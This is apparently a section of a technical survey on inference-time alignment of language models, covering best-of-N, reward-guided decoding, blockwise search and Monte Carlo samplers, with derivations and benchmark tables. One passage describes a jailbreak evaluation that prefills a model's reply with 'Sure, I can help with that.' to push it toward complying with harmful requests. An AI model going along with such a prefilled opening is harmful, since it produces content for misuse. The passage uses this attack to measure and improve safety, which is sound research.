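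Soft best-of-N approaches the target quickly only when β is fairly large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the target and the method's output is at most $\frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$. At β = 0.5, 64 draws reduce this bound to 0.02. At β = 0.1, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 55,000 draws. The bound can be pessimistic, but a small β is still difficult because the target puts nearly all its probability on the best answer, and no selection rule can return an answer that was not drawn.

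### The limit set by coverage

If the reference model gives an excellent answer with probability 0.1%, about 3,000 draws are enough to include it with 95% confidence, according to the bound from Hanneke and colleagues. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same rule of thumb in a proof, where an answer with probability 3/N appears among N draws more than 95% of the time.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model, whatever its reward. With 64 draws, the chance of seeing the excellent answer is only 6.2%, even though the best of the 64 scores higher under the reward model than a fresh draw from the reference model 98.5% of the time.

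Long answers make this worse. If an answer has ten sentences and each independently comes out well half the time, all ten come out well in one of every 1,024 draws on average, so 95% confidence again takes about 3,000 complete answers. If each sentence could be scored separately, keeping the best of eight versions of each would produce ten good sentences 96% of the time, while generating only as much text as eight complete answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a model of this kind and finds the same inefficiency in selecting whole blocks, though it acknowledges that real text has neither independent parts nor rewards that simply add up.

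### Does training escape the limit?

Reinforcement learning only partly solves the problem of finding rare answers. At the start, it is no more likely than best-of-N to produce a one-in-a-thousand answer. Its advantage is that it shares lessons between prompts, as described in the previous section. With one draw for each of the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, a habit that shows up in 0.1% of answers would appear about 31 times, which gives training something to reinforce. Best-of-N needs 693 draws per prompt for an even chance of finding it.

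RLHF's target distribution can raise an answer's probability by more than a factor of N, which is the limit for best-of-N. If all other answers have equal reward, an answer with 0.1% probability under the reference model reaches a probability of one half once its reward exceeds theirs by 6.9β. But this helps only if training finds the answer, and a habit shared across many prompts is much easier to find than the proof of one particular theorem. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, so does the target, however high the answer's reward.

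Demonstrations are a more complete way around the limits of the model's own samples. When people or a stronger model write the training answers, the model can learn things it would almost never have produced by itself. DPO can also train on outside answers, though its loss doesn't guarantee that the model becomes likely to produce them.

Training can also work alongside best-of-N. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, describe research on fine-tuning the reference model to improve its coverage of good answers, for instance by training it on its own best-of-N winners. They also note that worked examples in the prompt can improve coverage without changing the weights. Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. Nakano and colleagues note that it makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves a later best-of-N step less to choose from.

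### Choosing N from logged data

Choosing N requires an estimate of true quality at each N. The reward model's scores are not enough, because the top score keeps rising with N even when true quality falls.

Nakano and colleagues estimated best-of-N performance for every N from a single large pool of answers per question. They sorted the pool by the first reward model's scores and calculated how often each answer would rank first in a random subset of size N. They then used those frequencies as weights to average a second reward model's scores. The estimates predicted people's preferences well up to N = 64, but the method required a second score for every answer in the pool.

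A company's logs usually contain much less, with only one answer per prompt and one outcome, such as a rating or whether the user's problem got solved. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be enough to evaluate best-of-N. The method draws a pool of fresh answers to each logged prompt and scores them to find the logged answer's percentile, expressed as a fraction $u$. If there are no ties, best-of-N would return that answer $N u^{N-1}$ times as often as the reference model does, so the method gives its outcome that weight. A logged answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 2.9 for N = 4 but only 0.08 for N = 64. At the 99th percentile, the weight for N = 64 is 34.

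Weights this uneven make for noisy estimates, so the method adds a predictor of the true outcome. For each prompt it computes

$$\text{predicted outcome of the best-of-}N\text{ winner} \; + \; \text{weight} \times (\text{logged outcome} - \text{predicted outcome})$$

and then averages over prompts. A good predictor leaves little for the second term to do, which reduces the noise. With a bad predictor, the second term cancels the error on average, so the estimate remains unbiased.

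Choosing the N with the highest estimate is still risky, because it may rank first by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, Safe Improvement. For each candidate N, it computes a cautious lower limit on the gain over a single draw, set low enough that the limits hold for all candidates at once. It picks the N with the highest limit, or N = 1 if no limit is above zero. They prove that, given enough logged data, the chosen N is at least as good as a single draw with a probability of about 95% at their settings. This guarantee covers average quality, so individual prompts can still get worse answers.

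The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three answering models and two reward models. Each run used correctness labels for one answer to each of 3,973 prompts to choose N from the powers of two up to 256. The result was then measured on separate test questions. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over a single draw, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of 100 runs in which Safe Improvement chose an N that did worse than a single draw.

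| Reward model | Answering model | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe Improvement | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 | 0% |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 | 0% |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 | 0% |
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 | 0% |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 12% |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 14% |

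Being cautious about the number of draws (N) only lowered accuracy with the Skywork reward model, because 256 draws were best every time. Caution helped with Qwen and the weaker OASST reward model, where any N above 1 made results worse. In that setting, choosing the N with the highest estimate went wrong in 73% of runs, compared with 14% for Safe Improvement.

Still, 14% is well above the 5% that the theorem suggests. The theorem describes what happens as the logs grow, and at N = 256 the weights were so uneven that the 3,973 prompts carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in only 75% to 90% of runs, depending on the models. Allowing N = 512 raised the rate of harmful choices on Qwen to 33%. A simpler version that used the weights without the predictor chose a harmful N in 1% of runs on Qwen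 with OASST, but with Skywork it gained only 0.4 points instead of 2.2. A company with a few thousand logged outcomes would probably be wise to exclude the largest values of N from the candidates.

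## Guiding an answer while it is being written

Best-of-N finishes every answer before the reward model scores any of them. Guided decoding instead uses the reward at each step, raising the probability of tokens that tend to lead to high-scoring answers and lowering the probability of the rest. With perfect guidance, a single pass would produce a sample from the target distribution π*. The main difficulty is estimating how well an answer will score before it is finished.

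### The target distribution, one token at a time

Like every distribution over answers, π* is a product of next-token probabilities. To get one of them, take all the answers that start with the text so far plus the candidate token, add up their target probabilities, and divide by the total for all the answers that start with the text so far. Substituting the formula for π* gives

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{e^{V(y_{\le t})/\beta}}{e^{V(y_{<t})/\beta}}, \qquad V(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t} \right]$$

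Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $y_{\le t}$ is that text plus the candidate. The average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer, and $V$ is the value of the unfinished answer. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so exact guidance multiplies each candidate's reference probability by $e^{V/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose two tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and values 0 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its token's value gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.35 and 0.65, so the second token is now more likely than the first.

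The values are calculated from the possible endings. In the three-answer example from the earlier sections, suppose A starts with "No" and B and C start with "Yes". After "Yes", the reference model continues to B five times in six and to C once in six, so the value of "Yes" at β = 1 is $\log(\tfrac{5}{6}e + \tfrac{1}{6}e^2) \approx 1.25$. The value of "No" is 0. Guidance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.30 to 0.60, which is the combined target probability of B and C.

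That calculation averaged over only two endings. For real text, the sums are as impractical to compute as $Z(x)$. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that these sums grow exponentially with the length of the answer, so practical methods have to replace $V$ with an estimate. Errors in the estimates can build up over hundreds of tokens, which is one reason for the Monte Carlo methods in the next section.

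### Four sources of guidance

The estimate that takes the least computation comes from an ordinary reward model. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the reference model's most likely next tokens, appends each to the text so far, and scores the result as if it were a complete answer. It adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability and chooses the token with the highest total. Compared with always choosing the reference model's most likely token, this raised the average reward by 19.56%, and GPT-4 rated its answers as good or better in 64.33% of comparisons.

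*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead trains a value function. The reference model finishes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from the opening. Because the value function learns from one model's endings, a new answering model needs a new one, as Rashid and colleagues note. The value function also predicts the average reward, which is not exactly $V$. An opening that leads to a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance has the same average as one that always leads to 2. At β = 1, though, the first opening has a $V$ of 3.3, and exact guidance favours it over the second by a factor of 3.8.

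GenARM trains a small language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. In this design, which *UniARM* (2026) calls an autoregressive reward model, an answer's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss, so it needs no labels for individual tokens. To generate text, GenARM multiplies two next-token distributions and rescales:

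$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

One pass through the reward model $\pi_r$ scores every token in the vocabulary, whereas ARGS scores its candidates one by one. The same reward model can guide different answering models, including much larger ones, and users can combine several reward models with weights they choose.

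*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to models that also take images. It proves that the design can guide a model to any distribution that a conventional reward model could. However, training may not find the right scores. In the three-answer example, perfect training with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 makes $\pi_r$ proportional to $e^r$, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.91. The decoding rule at β = 1 then raises "Yes" to 0.81 instead of 0.60, because $\pi_r$ takes no account of how rarely the reference model continues to C. A different $\pi_r$ would give exactly 0.60, but the preference data push training away from it, because it would predict that people choose B over A only 48% of the time, when the true figure is 73%.

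The remaining source of guidance is the difference between a preference-tuned model and its untuned version. For each token, $\log \pi_{\text{tuned}} - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}$ measures how much tuning changed its probability, and adding this to a third model's log-probabilities transfers the change to that model. Emulated fine-tuning, described in the first section, works this way. If the tuned model had reached π* exactly, the difference would equal the change in $V/\beta$ from adding that token. But $V$ here depends on how the small tuned model would finish the answer, and the large model it guides might finish it differently. Weak-to-strong search, a coarser variant mentioned in Lin and Zhang's *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), ranks whole chunks of text by the same difference.

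| Method | What someone must train | What it needs from the models | New answering model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | An ordinary reward model, often available already | Next-token probabilities of the answering model | Works unchanged |
| Controlled Decoding | A value function, on the answering model's own endings | Next-token probabilities, or only sampled blocks in its blockwise form | Needs retraining |
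| GenARM | A small language model, on preference pairs | Next-token probabilities of both models | Works if the vocabularies match |
| Model difference | A small preference-tuned model, unless a tuned and untuned pair exists | Next-token probabilities of all three models | Works if the vocabularies match |

All four methods work without the answering model's weights, but not through an API that returns only finished answers. Mismatched vocabularies are less of an obstacle, since the reward model's top tokens can be converted into text and re-encoded for the answering model, as Chen and colleagues do. Training the small model can also be quick. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model took 0.4 hours to train, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for three methods that tuned the 7-billion-parameter answering model itself.

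### Why reward models misjudge unfinished answers

Suppose a user asks whether to lend a brother $5,000, and the two candidate openings are "No" and "That depends on". "No" is a complete answer, though a curt one, while "That depends on" is an unfinished sentence. A reward model trained only on whole answers may well score "No" higher, even if the better answer begins with "That depends on". Guidance requires an estimate of how good an answer each opening will lead to, which the model's training did not require it to make.

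Rashid and colleagues prove a general version of this. The training loss contains only the scores of complete answers, so the scores of fragments can take any value. Their example is a reward model that gives every fragment zero and every complete answer its proper score. This model fits the preference data perfectly, but text generated with its guidance follows the reference model exactly until the last token.

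In practice, a reward model's score for a partial answer partly predicts its score for the finished one. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, scored answers of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The third-block correlation is unsurprising because most of the answer is written by then. The first-block correlation is more informative, and it means that the partial score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the final score.

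To fix this, Rashid and colleagues propose PARGS, which trains the reward model on openings too. Each opening inherits the label of the answer it came from, so the first ten tokens of a preferred answer count as preferred to the first ten tokens of the rejected one. With enough data, the difference between two openings' scores gives the probability that the first belongs to the preferred answer. The guidance still isn't exact, because the resulting next-token rule is proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for each length of text. Rashid and colleagues prove this, and accept the mismatch in exchange for a method that runs in reasonable time.

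The table shows average rewards on 100 prompts per task. GPT2-large wrote the summaries, and 7-billion-parameter models did the other two tasks. Scores are comparable only within a column. Standard errors are roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the first two tasks and mostly about 0.1 for the third.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
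| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| RLHF with PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

Training on openings clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS 73% of the time. Some of the gain came from PARGS sampling its tokens, whereas ARGS always takes the top one. A version of PARGS that also took the top token scored 2.06. On dialogue, the difference is too small to show that either method is better.

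PARGS matched PPO on summaries, which is the best result here for guidance as a substitute for RLHF. Its results against DPO were mixed. GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 65% of the UltraFeedback comparisons, but the DPO model scored below plain sampling on that task, so its training had probably gone wrong. PARGS won only 27% of comparisons with DPO on dialogue and tied 14%. Best-of-10 was well ahead on both UltraFeedback and dialogue, according to both the reward scores and GPT-4.

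In a doctoral thesis, Rashid (2026) concludes that stable guidance depends on carefully designed token-level reward models. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster design.

### Token-level rewards against DPO

GenARM avoids the worst of the fragment problem because its reward model has to divide an answer's score among the tokens during training. This made a large difference in tests reported in *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods all started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Counting a tie as half a win, ARGS scored 26.2% against DPO, while GenARM scored 52.3%. The sampling error with 300 prompts is about three points, so GenARM and DPO were level.

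Shen and colleagues nevertheless see a flaw in the way GenARM divides the score. The loss constrains only the total, so a reward model can satisfy it by giving credit to words like "and" or "the" that have no bearing on quality. Their alternative, LLMdoctor, measures each token's importance before any training of the guide:

1. Prompt the frozen answering model in two ways, once to be helpful, accurate and polite, and once to leave out critical information.
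2. For every token of an answer in a preference dataset, compute the gap between its log-probabilities under the two prompts. Ignore the sign of the gap, and set small gaps to zero.
3. Make the reward positive if people preferred the answer and negative if they rejected it.
4. Train a smaller "doctor" model on these rewards, then multiply its next-token probabilities into those of the answering model, much as GenARM does.

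The training in step 4 draws on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. It requires the probability of any stretch of tokens to match the change in the text's estimated value from the start to the end of that stretch. This applies to every pair of positions, so a 100-token answer supplies 5,050 conditions to train on, compared with one preference label for the whole answer.

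In the same test, LLMdoctor scored 61.0% against DPO and 62.1% against GenARM. Keeping the small rewards instead of setting them to zero cut its score against DPO to 56.6%, which supports the idea that most tokens carry little information about preference. A weakness of step 3 is that a polite phrase or a correct fact in a rejected answer gets a negative reward, because the method discards the direction of the gap and uses only the label of the whole answer.

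A 7-billion-parameter doctor model also guided a 70-billion-parameter model. On the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the guided model had a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% against a small untuned model, compared with 82.0% for the same large model trained with DPO. The difference is well within the noise, but matching DPO is still notable because guidance didn't require training the large model.

### Choosing among blocks

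Guidance can also act on blocks of tokens instead of on each token. The previous section's example of a ten-sentence answer showed how much less work a search can take when it chooses each sentence separately. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* describes a similar method that samples several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one that the value function ranks highest, and continues from there. Users can start reading once the first block is chosen, rather than waiting for a set of complete answers. Like best-of-N, the method doesn't sample exactly from π*.

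Quamar and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of samples among the blocks. Their method, AdaSearch, splits a 128-token answer into four blocks and samples 120 candidate blocks in all. An even split gives each position 30 candidates, while one front-loaded schedule gives them 64, 32, 16 and 8. The reason for sampling more at the start is that early candidates differ more. On 50 prompts, the variance of the reward scores was nearly 46% lower in the second block than in the first, and more than 75% lower in the fourth.

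Best-of-30, included for comparison, generates the same number of tokens. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the searched answer to an ordinary sample from the same model, averaged over eight models. The front-loaded and back-loaded rows each combine three schedules.

| Method | HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | HarmfulQA (harmlessness) | IMDb (positive reviews) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
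|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 70.5 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 55.1 |
| Blocks, back-loaded | 72.5 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 57.6 |
| Blocks, even | 75.4 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| Blocks, front-loaded | 76.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 64.4 |

Most of the improvement over best-of-30 comes from choosing block by block. Giving earlier blocks more of the budget adds only one to two points over an even split, and using most of the budget late is clearly worse. On GSM8K, three of the eight models scored below 50%, meaning the judge rated their answers worse with the search. Quamar and colleagues suspect that reward models are poor at scoring long chains of reasoning.

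They also compared front-loaded search with DPO on HH-RLHF, where search scored 78.7% against 72.3% for DPO on a Llama model, and 81.3% against 80.0% on a Mistral model. The DPO runs were short, making one pass over a quarter of the training data, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The judge was told to consider only harmlessness, so a bland refusal can win. This limits both the DPO comparison and the headline finding that 7-billion-parameter models with search beat Llama-405B on these prompts. Perhaps more usefully, search still helped a Llama model that had already been through DPO, with a win rate of 73.2% over that model's ordinary answers.

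### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

Gradient-guided reward optimisation (GGRO), the method that Lin and Zhang introduce, leaves most tokens alone. It builds on evidence that models tend to go wrong at points where many continuations seem plausible. To find those points, it computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is 0 when one token is certain and $\log k$ when $k$ tokens are equally likely. The threshold for the safety tests was 1.5, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 4.5 tokens. GGRO then works through the answer in segments:

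1. The model writes as usual until the entropy reaches the threshold, which ends the segment.
2. The reward model scores the text. The gradient of that score estimates how much it would change if a different token stood at the start of the segment.
3. GGRO inserts the most promising token there, called a nudging token, and the model writes the rest of the segment again.
4. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest score and moves on.

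Step 2 needs the reward model's weights because the gradient can't be computed from a score alone. Step 4 scores fragments, which is problematic, but Lin and Zhang cite earlier findings that partial scores track final ones fairly well when a segment is complete in meaning, as segments cut at high-entropy points tend to be.

Best-of-N and blockwise search can only choose among continuations that the reference model produces, while GGRO can insert a nudging token that the model would almost never generate. This eases the coverage limit, but it also means that GGRO doesn't target π*.

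The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model of the same size. For the attack test, the researchers started the model's reply to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." and counted how often the model went on to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness out of ten, and the other figures are percentages.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
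|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0 | 6.0 | 8.03 | 84.0 | 44.1 |
| ARGS | 43.1 | 4.0 | 8.12 | 92.0 | 51.4 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 0.4 | 8.67 | 92.8 | 52.5 |
| GGRO | 26.2 | 3.6 | 8.75 | 94.3 | 54.0 |

GGRO stands out on safety. It cut successful attacks by about half, compared with just over a third for best-of-64. The gradient accounts for part of that reduction. Without it, GGRO becomes ordinary segment-by-segment search, and attacks succeeded 38% of the time instead of 26%. Removing the gradient lowered scores by only one or two points on the two sets of exam questions, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. GGRO was about as helpful as best-of-64, winning 45.3% of direct comparisons and losing 44.7%. Its safety advantage shrank with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, where it reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

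A small number of interventions was enough. At a threshold of 1.5, nudging tokens made up 9.7% of the text and 26% of attacks succeeded. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the share of nudging tokens to 16.2% but cut the attack success rate by only one percentage point. Raising the threshold to 2.0 increased the success rate to 38%.

Lin and Zhang did not compare GGRO with DPO or RLHF. The models that wrote the answers had already had preference training, so the results are evidence that GGRO can improve a tuned model, but they do not show how well it would work on an untuned one.

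## Monte Carlo methods that sample the target more faithfully

Guided decoding samples exactly from π* only when its value estimates are exact, and learned estimates never are. Monte Carlo methods correct for these errors by drawing repeated random samples, but they need more computation per answer.

### How small value errors multiply

Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy language of three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, to show how quickly small errors grow. The reference model picks each letter with equal probability, and the target is a random string that contains no *c*. Suppose the value function is perfect except that it overrates any string ending in *a* by 10%. (In this example and the next few, "value" means $e^{V/\beta}$, the factor that multiplies a candidate's probability.) Guided decoding then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524 instead of 0.5.

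These small errors multiply, so a string of 100 a's is 105 times too likely. Researchers compare whole distributions using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. Here it is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000, where 1 means the distributions don't overlap.

Guidance can also arrive too late. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a value function that lags one token behind, so it gives every candidate for the next token the same value. Guided decoding then reproduces the reference model. One step later, the estimates show whether the last token was a good choice, but guided decoding can't use this information because it never deletes a token.

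Errors don't build up like this if the estimate is the exact value function for some other reward. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why value functions derived implicitly from a model's own probabilities seem to guide generation better than ones trained to predict scores. Value functions trained that way aren't necessarily consistent from one token to the next.

### Letting the sampler backtrack

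Their remedy, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it gives a weight to every possible move and picks one at random in proportion to the weights:

- Adding a token has a weight equal to the token's reference probability times the estimated value of the longer text.
- Deleting the last token has a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text.

In the earlier three-answer example, A starts with "No" and B and C start with "Yes". At β = 1 the true value of "Yes" is $e^{1.25} \approx 3.5$. If the estimate is 7, guided decoding opens with "Yes" 75% of the time instead of 60%. VGB also moves to "Yes" too often, but it then deletes it too often as well. After "Yes", the weight for deleting is 7 and the weights for continuing to B or C add up to 3.5, so VGB deletes "Yes" two times in three, instead of half the time as it would with the correct estimate. In the long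 run the two errors cancel exactly, and the finished answers appear in the target proportions of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

The cancellation works for any positive estimate of the value of "Yes", as long as the scores of finished answers are exact. This condition is easy to meet in preference optimisation, because the reward model's scores define π*.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the walk gets close to its long-run behaviour in roughly $H^2$ steps for an answer of $H$ tokens. The walk may end on an unfinished answer and have to restart, which raises the total to about $H^3$, but a small modification reduces this to about $H^2$. For 100 tokens, $H^2$ scaling gives roughly 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for guided decoding and up to $2^{100}$ for rejection sampling of whole answers. If the estimates are good only on average,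 the guarantee is weaker. VGB then gives most of the target's typical answers a probability not too far below the right one, which is enough for a later best-of-N step to find them.

The main experiment used the Dyck grammar, the set of correctly nested brackets such as [()]. The researchers trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, then asked it to complete an opening of 16 round brackets, where it made many more mistakes. They compared VGB with blockwise best-of-N and blockwise rejection sampling, trying blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and 2 to 32 candidates. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct completions. In another experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths more closely than guided decoding did, but was no better on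 the types of data or the variety of the tests.

These experiments used right-or-wrong rewards, so they are evidence about sampling rather than about what people prefer. To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at its first finished answer, which the proof doesn't account for. In the three-answer example, stopping early would produce "Yes" 67% of the time, removing only about half of the error.

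### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects value errors without deleting anything. It writes several answers side by side and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the rest. With ten answers in progress, the three-answer example goes as follows on average:

1. Propose. The reference model writes ten openings, seven "No" and three "Yes".
2. Weight. Each opening gets its estimated value as a weight, 1 for "No" and 3.5 for "Yes".
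3. Resample. The method draws ten openings from this set in proportion to their weights, which gives four "No" and six "Yes".

In the next round, the reference model continues the ten openings to four A's, five B's and one C. Each answer's new weight is its $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by the value used in the previous round. The weights are 1 for A, 0.78 for B and 2.11 for C. Multiplying them by the counts and rescaling gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. If the estimate for "Yes" had been 7, more copies would have opened with "Yes", but their final weights would have been half as large, so the error cancels here too.

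With few copies, chance gets in the way. Four openings are all "No" 24% of the time, and then the method returns A whatever the weights. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that existing proofs need the number of copies to grow very large, while each extra copy adds the full cost of another answer. (Sequential Monte Carlo is also a common way to steer image models.)

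Madhow and colleagues propose applying rejection sampling to each step of generation. Exact rejection sampling requires a ceiling that no value can exceed, but when that ceiling is high, the sampler rejects almost everything. They train a network to predict a lower ceiling suited to the text so far, and accept a small error when a value exceeds it. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, the method matched best-of-N with 20% to 40% fewer model calls when the prompt was fixed.

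They also prove a bound on how far value errors can move the output from π*. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, as the error in the toy language does at first, and contains the factor $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2B}$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward divided by β. For rewards between −1 and 1, this factor is 3.7 at β = 1 but about 240 million at β = 0.1. Like the bounds on soft best-of-N, this bound is not very informative when β is small.

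### Markov chain Monte Carlo and QAlign

Markov chain Monte Carlo needs no value function. It starts with a finished answer, proposes a change, and decides at random whether to accept it, with odds that depend on the rewards. In the simplest version, each proposal is a fresh draw from the reference model, and the sampler accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta}\right)$$

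The chain always accepts a better answer and sometimes accepts a worse one. Once it reaches the target distribution, this rule keeps it there. At β = 1, the probability of a move from A to C is then 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the probability of a move from C to A is 0.21 × 0.70 × $e^{-2}$ ≈ 0.02, so the two balance. The table shows how the probabilities change from the first draw onwards.

| Steps | A | B | C |
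|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Target | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

At β = 0.5 the chain is slower. After ten steps C has a probability of 0.35, well short of its target of 0.52.

QAlign, the sampler that Faria and Smith introduce, keeps part of the current answer in each proposal:

1. Pick a position in the current answer at random, with every position equally likely.
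2. Keep everything before that position and let the reference model write a new ending.
3. Score the new answer and accept it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \cdot \frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}\right)$$

The length ratio corrects for the random choice of position, since the sampler is more likely to pick any given position in a short answer than in a long one. If the current answer has 200 tokens and a reward of 2, and the proposal has 250 tokens and a reward of 1.5, then at β = 1 the sampler accepts the proposal with probability $e^{-0.5} \times 0.8 \approx 0.49$. The reference model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so QAlign works with any API that can continue a partly written answer.

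Each step rewrites half the answer on average, so QAlign generates about half as many tokens as best-of-N for the same number of answers. But QAlign must run its steps in sequence, while best-of-N can generate all its answers in parallel. The beginning of the answer also changes slowly, because in a 200-token answer only one proposal in ten starts within the first 20 tokens. A chain that begins with a poor approach to the question may therefore keep it for a long time.

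Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on a sample of school mathematics problems, and kept that value for other tasks. This makes the chain move well, but it bases β on the sampler's acceptance rate rather than on how reliable the reward model is.

If the question has a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over all the samples in the chain instead of returning one at random. For open-ended text, it returns the sample with the highest average word overlap with the others, a rule called minimum Bayes risk. With enough samples from our three-answer target at β = 1, a vote would always return A, the worst answer, because A is still slightly more common than B. At β = 0.5, it would always return C.

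Importance sampling is a simpler way to estimate the same vote. It draws independent answers from the reference model and weights each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The two approaches converge as the number of samples grows, but independent draws can't build on a good answer. With the same models and 1,024 samples per question, QAlign solved 58.0% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 53.0% for the weighted vote and 49.4% for a vote that ignored the rewards. Faria and Smith also report that QAlign had a higher average across five benchmarks than a DPO-trained model.

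### Energy-guided test-time scaling

Energy-guided test-time scaling (ETS) again guides the model during writing, but uses trial runs instead of a learned value function. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the rule for exact guidance, which multiplies each candidate's reference probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its possible endings. They call this average the energy and prove that the rule also holds for diffusion language models, where a candidate is the text with a few more blanks filled in.

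ETS divides the answer into blocks, usually four or eight. For each block, it draws $M$ candidates, has the reference model complete each one $K$ times, and averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over each candidate's completions. It then picks one candidate with probability proportional to its average. With a single block and $\beta$ close to zero, ETS becomes best-of-N.

In the experiments the reward came from the model itself. A completion earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. With β set to 0.1, a match had a weight of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ and a miss had a weight of 1. In one worked example, a word problem about the profit on a renovated house, each of five candidate openings had three completions. The majority answer, $70,000, came up twice after one opening, once after another and never after the other three. Averaging the weights over each opening's completions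 gave energies of about 14,685, 7,343, 1, 1 and 1, so ETS chose between the two leading openings with odds of about two to one.

Li and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most on the order of $I/\sqrt{M} + I\epsilon$, where $I$ is the number of blocks, $M$ is the number of candidates and $\epsilon$ is the error in the energies. Halving the first term takes four times as many candidates. The constants are large enough that, with the experiments' settings of at most 20 candidates and at least four blocks, the bound is above 1. It is then uninformative, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The case for ETS at realistic budgets therefore depends on its test results.

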